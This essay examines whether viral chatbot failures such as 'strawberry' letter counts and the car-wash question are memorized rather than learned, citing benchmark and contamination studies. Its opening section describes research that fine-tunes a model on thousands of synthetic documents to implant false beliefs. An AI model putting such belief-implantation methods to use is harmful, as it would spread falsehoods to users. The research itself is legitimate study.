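In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested whether a warning prevents a model from absorbing a falsehood. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that treated a false claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. In one version, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Another version also pointed out which parts were false.

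The warnings made little or no difference for plausible claims, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air, but they weakened the effect of absurd ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. When the researchers asked the model directly about the documents, it easily identified them as unreliable, but it apparently didn't apply this ability while training on them.

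A warning worked far better when it also gave the model a role to play. The researchers fine-tuned the model on chats whose opening instructions said the claims were false and told it to pretend they were true. When they removed those instructions, the model no longer repeated the claims.

This makes it possible that posts mocking the answer "two" also teach it, since two r's is a plausible number to a model that counts letters badly. But the documents in the experiment argued for the false claim at length after a short warning, while a strawberry post usually gives the wrong number briefly and then corrects it. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025), a position paper, recommends a format close to that of the strawberry posts. It proposes making 5–10% of fine-tuning text out of false claims, each labeled as false and paired with the correct information, so that models learn to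 reject them. If the correction is what matters, most strawberry posts should do more good than harm.

Nearly all the posts quote the same wrong number, and this consistency does favor the error. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports that false statements can be harder for models to filter out when they are consistent with each other than when they vary. The finding comes from controlled experiments, and the paper does not extend it to commercial models.

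No experiment here used text that gives a wrong answer and then immediately corrects it, so the net effect of such posts is uncertain. A model might well learn both answers and give one or the other depending on the prompt. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained on the false law of gravity behaved similarly. It used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

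### The answer or the method

A model that learns the right answer to a viral failure may not learn the skill the question tested. Even for plain facts, learning to answer a question does not guarantee that a model will use the answer elsewhere. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents, and the models then gave the false answer to direct questions 95.8–100% of the time. When the same models played Guess the Capital, a card game that depended on those facts, they made the false choice only 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on matching true documents.

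Slocum and colleagues got much wider effects from their 40,000 documents. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F applied that belief when writing software for an oven. The variety of the documents was a major reason. Training on different kinds of documents, such as news articles and textbooks, had wider effects than training on paraphrases of one description.

Repeated exposure teaches a model facts more easily than skills. Winogrande is a good test of this because its sentences come in pairs with opposite answers, like the earlier ones about a man and his son. Wei and colleagues put one sentence from each pair in the training data and tested the models on the other. The models did worse on these second sentences than on sentences from pairs they had never seen, because they repeated the answer they had learned for the first.

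Changing the format caused trouble too. When the researchers planted Winogrande items as multiple-choice questions and then tested them as fill-in-the-blank sentences, more copies led to lower accuracy. Nor did planting many items from a test help with the rest of it, apart from small gains on PopQA and in some versions of HellaSwag. (ELLie, a test of sentences with missing words, looked like a large exception until the researchers noticed that many of its questions share the same first sentence. The "unseen" questions had close relatives in the training data.)

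*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result for Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. If Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights", then Ann is the knight and Ben is the knave. If Ben instead says "One of us is a knight and the other is a knave", then Ben is the knight and Ann is the knave.

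The researchers wrote a program that generates such puzzles and makes small changes to them that alter the answer. This let them define a memorization score:

memorization = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Consistency is the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles but only 30 of those after the change, its accuracy is 0.9, its consistency is 1/3, and its score is 0.9 × (1 − 1/3), or 0.6. This means the model solved 60 of the 100 puzzles without a reliable method.

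Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on about 1,000 puzzles at a time. Both memorized heavily, with memorization scores of around 50% on training puzzles involving eight people. They also learned the method as they memorized, getting better at new puzzles, including ones with more or fewer people than those they had trained on. As training continued, the memorization score rose, but when puzzles the models had solved were changed, the models failed a smaller share of them.

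After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only the final answers, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new ones, up from nearly none. Guessing can't explain this, because a correct solution has to identify all eight people and there are 256 possible combinations. Training on written-out reasoning generally worked even better.

Llama 3 8B improved even when every training answer was wrong, probably because a wrong answer usually still got some of the people right. GPT-4o mini did not, but it improved when at most half the answers were wrong. A varied set of examples can therefore teach a method despite many errors.

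Bordt and Pawelczyk found a similar benefit in pretraining. They replaced 0.09% of a model's training data with generated school-level math problems. The model became much better at these problems and slightly better at ones that needed more steps than any it had trained on.

The amount of planted text does not fully explain why Hubble's models failed to improve in the same way. All the planted material in Hubble made up 0.08% of the smaller dataset, almost the same share, though the test questions were only part of it. A more likely reason is that the same few rules solve every Knights and Knaves puzzle, and the math problems also share much of their method. Winogrande sentences draw on unrelated pieces of common sense, so knowing who is too heavy to lift in one sentence helps little with the next.

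### One famous word compared with thousands

Letter counting resembles the logic puzzles, because one procedure works for every word. Training on varied examples should therefore teach a model that procedure, and Conde and colleagues' fine-tuning of GPT-4o partly did.

Repeating the strawberry question does much less to teach a model to count letters than training it on many different words. Training changes the weights to reduce prediction errors. A model that always writes "three" after this question gets the answer right, and once it does so reliably, more copies leave almost nothing to correct. With thousands of words and different answers, a model can still memorize each answer, as Xie and colleagues saw with puzzles, but a method for counting reduces the errors on all of them at once.

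This is an inference, since none of these experiments repeated a single item and then measured the whole skill. Hubble comes closest, and its Winogrande results suggest that repetition could even make a model worse at close variants. Posts that spell out "strawberry" and number each r might teach somewhat more because they show the steps. But those steps always use the same ten letters in the same order, so a model can memorize them as easily as the answer. Ten thousand counting exercises with different words would be far more likely to teach a model to count than ten thousand posts about "strawberry".

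## Letter counting: strawberry, blueberry and cranberry

Premise 3 is that a model can learn the answer to a viral failure without gaining the skill. Testing this on letter counting requires comparing the same model's answers for "strawberry" and for words that nobody has made famous. Researchers, journalists and ordinary users have been doing this since 2024, mostly informally. Their results suggest that at least one OpenAI model had learned the answer for "strawberry" but could not count reliably, while several models from other companies could count the letters in ordinary words.

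### What made a word hard in 2024

The best evidence of how well models counted letters early on comes from *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, published in December 2024. Fu and colleagues gave eight models 10,000 words, picked at random from a list of about a third of a million, and asked how many times each letter appeared in each word. A model failed on a word if it got any count wrong. The best model, GPT-4o, failed on 17% of the words. The four models with between 7 and 11 billion parameters failed on 63–74%.

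The researchers then looked for properties of a word that correlated with errors. They used the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is close to 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly.

| Property of the word | Correlation with errors (range over eight models) |
| --- | --- |
| How common the word is | −0.05 to 0.02 |
| How common its tokens are | −0.15 to −0.08 |
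| Number of tokens | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Number of letters | 0.40 to 0.59 |
| Number of repeated letters | 0.45 to 0.72 |

Models did no better on common words than on rare ones, so seeing a word often in ordinary text had not taught them its letter counts. Most errors involved repeated letters. When a letter occurred two or three times in a word, the models' wrong answers were mostly too low. Answering that "strawberry" has two r's is a typical error of this kind.

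A model that has had no special help with "strawberry" should find "raspberry" and "cranberry" about as hard, because all three words are of similar length and have three r's, two of them side by side. If a model gets "strawberry" right and "cranberry" wrong, the difficulty of the count is unlikely to be the reason.

(The researchers' prompt included a worked example to show the format they wanted, and the example was "strawberry", with its three r's. They printed the prompt in the paper, so even a study of the problem put another copy of the answer online.)

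### Blueberry

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and users soon noticed that ChatGPT counted three b's in "blueberry", which has two. In one widely shared conversation, it kept answering three despite repeated corrections, even when the user typed the word in ways that changed its tokens and in some cases split it into single letters. Someone else asked the same question and got the right number. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the router, the software that decides which version of GPT-5 handles a question, had been broken at the time. It was therefore unclear from the screenshots which model had made the mistake.

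A programmer then tested ten models much more carefully, using a script to ask each one the same question many times with default settings and no other instructions. A separate model extracted the number from each reply. The ten were GPT-5 Chat, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano, two openly available OpenAI models (gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b), Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

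The script first prompted each model 100 times to count the r's in "strawberry". Nine of the ten models were right every time. The tenth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sometimes answered two and sometimes four.

The programmer then asked 274 times how often b appears in "blueberry". GPT-5 Chat, which had just scored 100 out of 100 on "strawberry", was usually wrong. It did just as poorly when the programmer sent the question straight to OpenAI's service for that model, so the broken router did not cause the errors. Most other models were still perfect, including some that do no separate reasoning before they answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-20b made some mistakes. In one wrong answer, gpt-oss-20b guessed that the count was probably one and never spelled the word out.

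GPT-5 Chat's replies typically opened with the claim that "blueberry" has three b's, then tried to locate them. One reply listed "blueberrby" as the place where the third b occurs. Many of the correct replies also opened with three and reached two only after going through the letters. The number came before the count, much as it did when Reflection 70B misspelled "strawberry" and still finished on three. Three is the correct answer for "strawberry", so GPT-5 Chat may have given that famous answer because the question looked similar, though it could have arrived at three in some other way.

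The results for GPT-5 Chat fit premise 3 well. Models find it harder to count a letter that occurs three times than one that occurs twice, so "blueberry" should have been the easier question. GPT-5 Chat was perfect on the harder, famous question and usually wrong on the easier one, so it had probably learned the answer to "strawberry". The programmer suspected this too, and thought the big developers had likely put the strawberry question into their training data on purpose.

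The other models may well have seen the "strawberry" answer too, but their results show that a model can pass on "strawberry" without relying on memory. The posts about "blueberry" were days old, too recent to have been in the training data of any model in the test. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 spelled the word out and checked it letter by letter. Luck isn't a good explanation for a perfect score either, because a model that was wrong 1% of the time would have only about a 6% chance of answering 274 times without a mistake.

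Even if their developers had trained them on letter counts for many different words, they had learned more than one famous answer.

### Misspelled and invented words

"Blueberry" is an ordinary word, so a model has plenty of chances to learn its spelling. Misspelled and invented words are a harder test because a model can't rely on having learned the spelling.

Rabe and colleagues, who built spelling information into their small models, tried such words on commercial chatbots on November 16, 2025. They report that the most advanced models answered the plain strawberry question correctly but that slight changes could still cause errors. Their examples come from ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini, and include a made-up word. An extra r in "strawberry" and a stray parenthesis were enough to make Gemini answer incorrectly.

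The researchers say they selected these examples from a few attempts to make the models fail, and that the examples weren't hard to find. The examples show that the failures exist, but not how common they are. They are still a useful check on the blueberry result, because a company's models can count the letters perfectly in an unpublicized dictionary word without having a method that works on any string of letters.

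In a second appendix, Rabe and colleagues think developers have explicitly trained recent models on the strawberry question, and they offer screenshots from January 7, 2026 as evidence. This evidence is indirect at best, because a screenshot shows how a model behaved but not which examples its developer trained it on.

A model can still count the letters in a misspelled word correctly. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) reproduces a reasoning model's working on "strawberrry", which has four r's. The model found all four, then considered whether the user had meant the normal spelling, which it wrongly said has two r's. It went back and forth several times but kept returning to four. In *The First Impression Problem*, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, wavered in a similar way over the ordinary spelling.

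In both cases the model seems to have memorized the wrong number for the famous word, and spelling the word out gave it a way to check that number. This suggests that a model with a memorized answer may still count correctly if it can work through the letters first, and that a quick reply is more likely to reveal the memorized answer.

### Cranberry

*GPT-5.2 still counts two r's in strawberry* (Gülen, 2025) reports that at the end of 2025 OpenAI's ChatGPT, running the newly released GPT-5.2, still counted two r's in "strawberry", and also two in "raspberry". Claude, Gemini, Grok, Qwen, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot all got "strawberry" right. ChatGPT correctly counted the four i's, four s's and two p's in "Mississippi", so it could sometimes do a hard count, but "Mississippi" is something of a special case because English speakers so often spell it out.

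Gülen does not say how many times ChatGPT was asked the question or whether its reasoning was switched on, and the report conflicts with Rabe and colleagues' statement that the most advanced models could answer the plain question. If the report is right, it is evidence against the idea that models keep getting a viral question right once the answer has been learned. GPT-5 Chat had answered correctly 100 times out of 100 four months earlier, and the answer was still online. One possible explanation is that OpenAI taught GPT-5 Chat the answer in post-training but did not do the same for GPT-5.2. Another is that the two tests used different settings.

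On April 28, 2026, ChatGPT's official X account posted "at long last" and announced that ChatGPT could now pass the strawberry test and solve the car wash question. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026) reports that users then swapped in "cranberry", and that one of them, Nathan Espinoza, replied with a screenshot in which ChatGPT found only one r.

TechRadar's AI editor then tried both words on GPT-5.5. ChatGPT correctly counted three r's in "strawberry" but only two in "cranberry". When the editor questioned the second answer, ChatGPT replied that it had made a "counting error".

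"Cranberry" has three r's, as "strawberry" does, so a model that had learned a loose rule, such as "three r's in the berry question", would have passed by accident. If GPT-5.5 had learned an answer, then, it had learned it only for "strawberry". That is narrower than what GPT-5 Chat had learned, if GPT-5 Chat was carrying over the strawberry answer when it found three b's in "blueberry".

TechRadar suggests that OpenAI may have hard-coded a solution for specific cases. Taken literally, this would mean a rule outside the model that detects the question and supplies the answer. A few training examples about "strawberry", or enough web pages about it, would produce the same behavior, so it's impossible to tell from the replies which of these happened.

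The evidence is also thin. People who reply to a boast are looking for failures, and anyone who got the right number for "cranberry" had little reason to post it. TechRadar's check is better because the editor set out to see whether the error would recur. It did, although with a different wrong number. But the article reports only one answer per word, compared with hundreds in the blueberry test.

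The April errors look like the reverse of what people saw in 2024, when a commenter on Language Log found that a chatbot got "raspberry" and "loganberry" right but "strawberry" wrong. Less than two years later, ChatGPT got the famous word right and a less famous one, "cranberry", wrong. Publicity would produce this change, but one commenter and two cranberry replies are too few to establish a trend.

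### The newest models

A new letter-counting failure spread in September 2026. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which a content creator known as Husk asks ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's are in "seventeen". ChatGPT spelled the word aloud correctly but said it had three e's instead of four, and would not change its answer.

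ChatGPT had told Husk that it was running GPT-6, one of the newest models. According to Landymore, an OpenAI employee replied that voice mode used an older model, GPT-Live-1. It can hand a question to a stronger model but had not done so here. The video therefore shows that people could still get a wrong count from ChatGPT in September 2026, but it is not evidence about GPT-6. It also shows why identifying the model in a screenshot or video takes more than the chatbot's own claim.

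Nobody seems to have published a test that compares "strawberry" with less famous words on the GPT-6 series, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The closest is *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind benchmark from November 2026. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues started from AI failures that people had shared on X and Reddit, worked out which simple skills they involved, and wrote new questions to test those skills. They kept a question only if at least three out of four people could solve it and at least one of several recent models got it wrong at least once.

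They also wrote variants of each question by changing names, reordering clauses or altering a picture. The finished test has 136 families of four questions, 544 in all. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without search or other tools.

The main score measures whether a model is right every time. If *c* of a model's six answers to a question are correct, the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct is

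C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. A single mistake has a large effect. With five correct answers out of six, the score is 5/15, or one third. To score a whole family, the researchers multiply the figures for its four questions, which gives the chance of 16 correct answers with no misses.

The five best models were correct on 96–98% of individual attempts, but their family scores were between 80.5% and 92.4%. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right.

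These questions were new, so the models could not have memorized the answers from viral posts. The newest models can evidently handle most questions of the kind that used to go viral, so their correct answers to the old ones do not necessarily come from memory.

The benchmark has no category for letter counting, so the models' skill at it is less certain. The closest categories are small groups of questions about editing or reversing strings and about following rules for manipulating symbols. However, 73% of the wrong answers were on visual tasks, and Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with pictures. A model that solves nearly all such text puzzles would probably do well at counting the letters in "cranberry" too.

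Smaller, openly available models are still unreliable. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on spelling tasks, including counting all the letters in a word. On this task, with four worked examples in the prompt, the 2-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 69.8%, the 9-billion version 88.0% and the 27-billion version 95.8%.

Step-by-step reasoning helped most on words that take many tokens. For English words of six or more tokens, accuracy was 46.2% without it and 75% with it, although the two figures come from partly different sets of models. But Qwen3.6-27B identified palindromes correctly less often with reasoning (88.6%) than without it (95.2%).

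### Could something else explain the record?

The most common alternative explanation is tokenization. Tokenizers split words in different places, so the letters in "cranberry" might be harder for a model to count than those in "strawberry". Larni and colleagues found some support for this by comparing English words with random strings of the same length, which tokenizers split into smaller pieces (1.9 letters per token on average, against 3.2 for the English words). Accuracy did not reliably differ in most of their 197 comparisons, but models did better on the random strings in 23 of the 25 that showed a clear difference. Models seem to do somewhat better when each token contains fewer letters.

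Other results suggest that tokenization is not the main problem. When a letter occurs twice in a word, Fu and colleagues found similar error rates whether both copies were in the same token or in different ones. GPT-5 Chat's error with "blueberry" also seems hard to attribute to tokens, because ChatGPT repeated the error when the user split the word into single letters.

Tokenization is an even weaker explanation for why the answer for one word changed over time. According to Gülen, the GPT-5 series uses a tokenization method that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o and o4-mini. "Strawberry" was therefore presumably split into the same pieces throughout, while the answer went from two to three, back to two, and to three again. Gülen nevertheless attributes the other chatbots' success to their different tokenizers, but that can't be the full explanation, because one of those chatbots was Copilot,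 which relies on OpenAI's models.

Models may also encode the right count internally but give a wrong answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) studied openly available models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. On questions whose answer was one, two or three, the models did little better than guessing. Yet a simple classifier could often read the correct count from their internal activity, and some components in the last layers made the correct answer less likely.

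If this is right, a model might need very little training to start answering correctly. Training on "strawberry" might let the model answer correctly for that word alone, or it might weaken the interference for every word, in which case premise 3 would be false.

The finding calls for caution because long words tend to contain more repeated letters, so a classifier can guess a count quite well from a word's length. Acharya and colleagues point out that Datta and colleagues ran no control tasks. In Acharya and colleagues' experiments, classifiers that used a model's internal activity beat guesses based on such clues only after the researchers chose words for which the clues didn't help.

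Acharya and colleagues also found a sign of real improvement in larger models. When they asked a question about a word, such as what its last letter is, information about the answer appeared in the later layers, at the point where the model was about to reply. This effect grew with model size, but the information stored with the word itself did not reliably increase. Larger models may therefore be better at combining the spelling information they store, and that improvement would not depend on viral posts.

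The hardest explanation to rule out is that models are just erratic. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked models how many items were in a short list, which they distinguish from counting letters. In one comparison, Qwen 2.5 32B was right 100% of the time for lists of ten items and 5% of the time for lists of eleven. Different models had different weak spots. Counting ten-item lists is not a famous test, so a model can be perfect on one question and almost always fail a very similar one without any contamination.

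GPT-5.5's mistake with "cranberry" could be a gap of this kind, and so could GPT-5 Chat's with "blueberry". But erratic behavior does not explain why both models were right about "strawberry" and wrong about the other word. That could still be a coincidence, or it could happen because people start from "strawberry" and try other words until a model fails. A learned answer is the better explanation for GPT-5 Chat, where the contrast held over hundreds of trials. It is also plausible for GPT-5.5, but someone would need to repeat the question many times, with a range of words that have three r's, to show that it is likely.

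## The car wash question: a failure with a known date

Posts about "strawberry" built up over months, so it is hard to name a later chatbot that had certainly never seen the question. But the car wash question dates from February 15, 2026, when a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 meters away, then asked, "Should I walk or drive?" Jo (2026) recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* that ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral's chatbot all recommended walking. The post then drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

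The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. Some people defended the chatbots, including one quoted by IBM who called the question a "stupid and unclear example". The question doesn't say where the car is, but driving is only an option if the car is at home. If it were already at the car wash, the person asking would have nothing to drive there.

Because the date is known, researchers can test premise 3 more cleanly. Models that answered correctly in the first few days had no help from the publicity, so researchers can compare them with later models on both the famous question and less famous ones like it.

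### The first week

On February 19, four days after the original post, Wunderlich (2026) published *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning, with no other instructions. On a single run, 11 of the 53 models chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked every model the question ten more times.

| Correct answers out of ten | Number of models | Which models |
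| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite |
| 8 | 2 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning |
| 7 | 1 | GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-OSS-120B and others |
| 0 | 33 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, every Llama and Mistral model, and others |

Only five models were right every time. The overall share of correct answers hardly changed, from 21% on the first run to 20% across the 530 later ones, but some models had passed the first run by luck.

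Nearly all the wrong answers were based on the argument that 50 meters is a short walk and that walking saves fuel. Claude Opus 4.5 came closer than most to the right answer when it suggested that the user "walk to the car wash, then drive your car through the wash".

A company called Rapidata put the same question, with the same two choices, to 10,000 people. Of these, 71.5% chose "drive". (Wunderlich writes that people therefore did better than 48 of the 53 models. By the table it should be 46, because the two models with eight correct answers also beat them.)

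Wunderlich's employer, Opper, sells developers access to many companies' models. It also sells tools for giving models more context, which the article recommends as a remedy for failures like this one, so Opper could gain if models look unreliable. But the test is easy to repeat, and anyone can download the data from every run. Jo independently got the same result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered incorrectly in all 20 trials without special instructions.

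The models that passed that week serve as a control group. Their pretraining had ended before the question appeared, and a developer is very unlikely to have retrained a model within four days to fix one question. About one model in ten could therefore answer reliably without help from the publicity, and a later model that passes may not have needed that help either.

A model could pass in February without understanding the question. Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro, which can search the web, passed the first run by arguing that driving 50 meters is cleaner than walking, because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. Sonar repeated this argument in all ten later runs but concluded each time that the user should walk.

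Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older and cheaper model, answered correctly ten times out of ten, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did so only four times. The cheaper model may just tend to answer "drive", and one question isn't enough to tell.

### The same model with different instructions

Jo became interested in the question because InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews, answered "drive", while the chatbots Jo tried all recommended walking. To find out why, Jo changed the distance in the question to 100 meters, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different parts of such a program's instructions, and asked the question 20 times with each.

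Telling the model that it was an expert adviser made no difference. When Jo also described the user and mentioned that the car was in the driveway, the model was right six times. When Jo instead told it to write down the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order, it was right 17 times. The model had described the task as something to do with the car in all 17 of those replies, and as something to do with the person in the three wrong ones.

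In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials with the same short instructions. Jo then put the four steps inside InterviewMate's full instructions, which had grown to more than 60 lines and told the model to lead with specifics. With one user profile the model was never right in 20 trials, and with another it was right six times. In one reply, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly worked out that the car had to be at the car wash.

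Sonnet 4.5 evidently had the knowledge to answer the car wash question in February, when it was failing every time. A company can therefore change a chatbot's answer to the question by editing the system prompt, without new training.

### Moving the car wash farther away

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models that say "drive" do so because the car has to be at the car wash. It first appeared in March 2026, and the current version includes tests from July.

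In one experiment they varied the distance. They used seven openly available models, which let them read off how probable each possible next word was. After each question they added the word "Final:" and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive":

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means the model favors walking, and a negative score means it favors driving. Li and colleagues calculated the score at 14 distances between 10 meters and 100 kilometers. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far.

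If a model's answer depended entirely on the car having to be there, the researchers argue, its car wash scores would form a flat line below zero. None of the seven models produced one. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | Car wash score at 10 m | Coffee score at 10 m | Car wash: first distance favoring "drive" | Coffee: first distance favoring "drive" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
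| Qwen3-8B | +5.0 | +13.8 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.4 | +6.1 | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m | 500 m |

A score of +4.9 means that Qwen3-32B was about 130 times as likely to continue with "walk" as with "drive". In every model, the preference for walking weakened as distance increased, in much the same way on both trips. Having to wash the car lowered the score by a fairly steady amount, but at short distances this was usually too little to change the answer.

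GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, was the only one of the seven models to favor driving at 100 meters, the distance in the researchers' version of the question. Having to wash the car lowered its score by 2.5 on average, almost the same as for Qwen3.5-27B (2.4), which favored walking. But GPT-OSS-120B had only a weak preference for walking to begin with, even to a coffee shop 10 meters away, so a small shift was enough to make it favor driving. Li and colleagues conclude that it arrives at "drive" the same way the other models arrive at "walk", and that its correct answer makes it look better at reasoning than it is.

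This is a little harsh. GPT-OSS-120B did favor walking to a nearby coffee shop and driving to a nearby car wash, which is the right pattern. A flat line is also a strict standard, because a sensible person might be surer about driving 10 kilometers than 10 meters. Better evidence for the researchers' view is that the model slightly favored walking to a tire shop 10 meters away to have a flat tire replaced. (Even this example is awkward, since driving on a flat tire is a bad idea, and elsewhere in the paper it serves as an example of something that won't work.)

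GPT-OSS-120B's success also depended on the method. In Opper's test, where it had to give its reasoning, it chose "drive" only once in ten runs.

### Couches and lamps

A model that recommends driving for every errand would always pass the car wash question, but it would fail if asked whether to walk to the car wash to buy a gift card. Li and colleagues used this idea to build CORE-100, a benchmark of 100 scenarios with two versions each. In the first version, a hidden condition rules out the tempting choice. In the second, a small edit removes that condition and makes the tempting choice correct. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" changes the right answer because a couch is far too heavy to carry.

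These items are pairs of nearly identical questions with different correct answers, so no fixed answer can pass both. To check the answers, five people judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on each version and two other people agreed that only the intended fact had changed. Judging by its label, the car wash scenario from the researchers' earlier benchmark appears to have failed this check, so the famous question may not be in CORE-100.

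Ten models answered each version seven times. Li and colleagues scored them by what they call selectivity:

S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is how often a model chose the cautious option, such as driving, when the hidden condition applied, and p_R is how often it did so when the condition did not apply. A perfect model would score 1 − 0 = 1, and one that always chose the cautious option would score 1 − 1 = 0.

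GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, chose the cautious option in 91.6% of samples when that option was right and in 30.6% when it was wrong. Its selectivity was 0.916 − 0.306 = 0.610. It would score 91.6% on an ordinary test, which contains only questions with a hidden condition. Its accuracy across both versions, weighted equally, was (91.6 + 69.4) / 2 = 80.5%.

Ordinary accuracy overstated the performance of all ten models by 4 to 11 percentage points. It does this whenever a model is too cautious more often than it misses a hidden condition, which was true of all ten. The table shows results for five of the models and for the people who judged the scenarios. The last column covers only the 16 scenarios that resemble the car wash question.

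| | p_A | p_R | S | p_A on items like the car wash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | not reported |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest ordinary accuracy of the ten models but came fourth once the second versions were counted. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than the human raters. The raters' score is probably too high, because the researchers had dropped the scenarios on which the raters disagreed.

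Paired scoring can also change whether a fix appears to work. Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to begin by listing the conditions that must hold, then answer. On their earlier benchmark, the share of questions it got right in all ten attempts rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. On CORE-100, the same instruction barely changed p_A but raised p_R by about five points, so the model became slightly less selective.

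Jo's result with the four steps is open to the same doubt, since Jo never asked Claude a question to which "walk" was the right answer. The most similar instruction Li and colleagues tried was to break the goal into steps. It clearly improved selectivity in only one of four models, and only by 0.04.

Grading can also go wrong. When a grading model had information about the hidden condition in the first version of a scenario, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the second version as wrong.

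Li and colleagues warn that contamination from the viral question may have raised p_A, and they think pairing only partly corrects for this. If a model had learned from the publicity to say "drive" whenever somebody mentions an errand, p_R would rise too and its selectivity would not improve. But if it had learned only that people must drive when the car itself needs something done, it would get both versions of a car wash question right and could still overlook other kinds of hidden conditions.

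### The kind of question that started it

Li and colleagues sorted the scenarios into five types by their hidden conditions. The car wash question belongs to the type in which an object has to be present at the destination. When that condition applied, the ten models together chose correctly in 73% of samples, compared with 92% or more on each of the other four types. When the question was whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models chose "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

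GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 47% of samples on the car wash type and in all samples on the other four types. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time on the car wash type. Claude Opus 4.6 was already answering the original question reliably in February, so publicity isn't needed to explain its score.

The question had been famous for five months when Li and colleagues ran these tests. If models had learned from that exposure to say "drive" by habit, they should have missed few conditions of the car wash type and been overcautious when the condition was removed. Instead, they missed this type most often, and they were overcautious on it no more often (19% of samples) than on the other types (21% to 28%). Some models may have learned the famous answer, but exposure had not made this type of question easy in general.

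The researchers' earlier benchmark, HOB, allows a rough comparison of models released before and after the car wash question appeared. On prompts of the same type, GPT-5.2, released before the question, was right on 63.3% of attempts, and GPT-5.4, released after it, on 60.6%. The scores show no sign of improvement, but a later model would be a better test because GPT-5.4 came out so soon after the original post that OpenAI may not have had time to train it on the question.

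### Harder traps

The car wash question tests whether a model notices an unstated condition before answering, a skill that applies to much more than errands. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill with 1,145 requests that are impossible for some everyday reason, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refueling a battery-electric car at a gas station. Each request includes numbers that could lead the model to start calculating. To pass, the model has to point out the problem without also supplying a plan.

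On this benchmark, called SaliTrap, Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding 54.8% of the traps. Eight models avoided fewer than 30%. These figures don't measure how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected requests that caused failures. They tried each draft on a strong model. If that model avoided the trap, another model rewrote the request to hide the problem better. Only drafts that had caused a failure could enter the final set.

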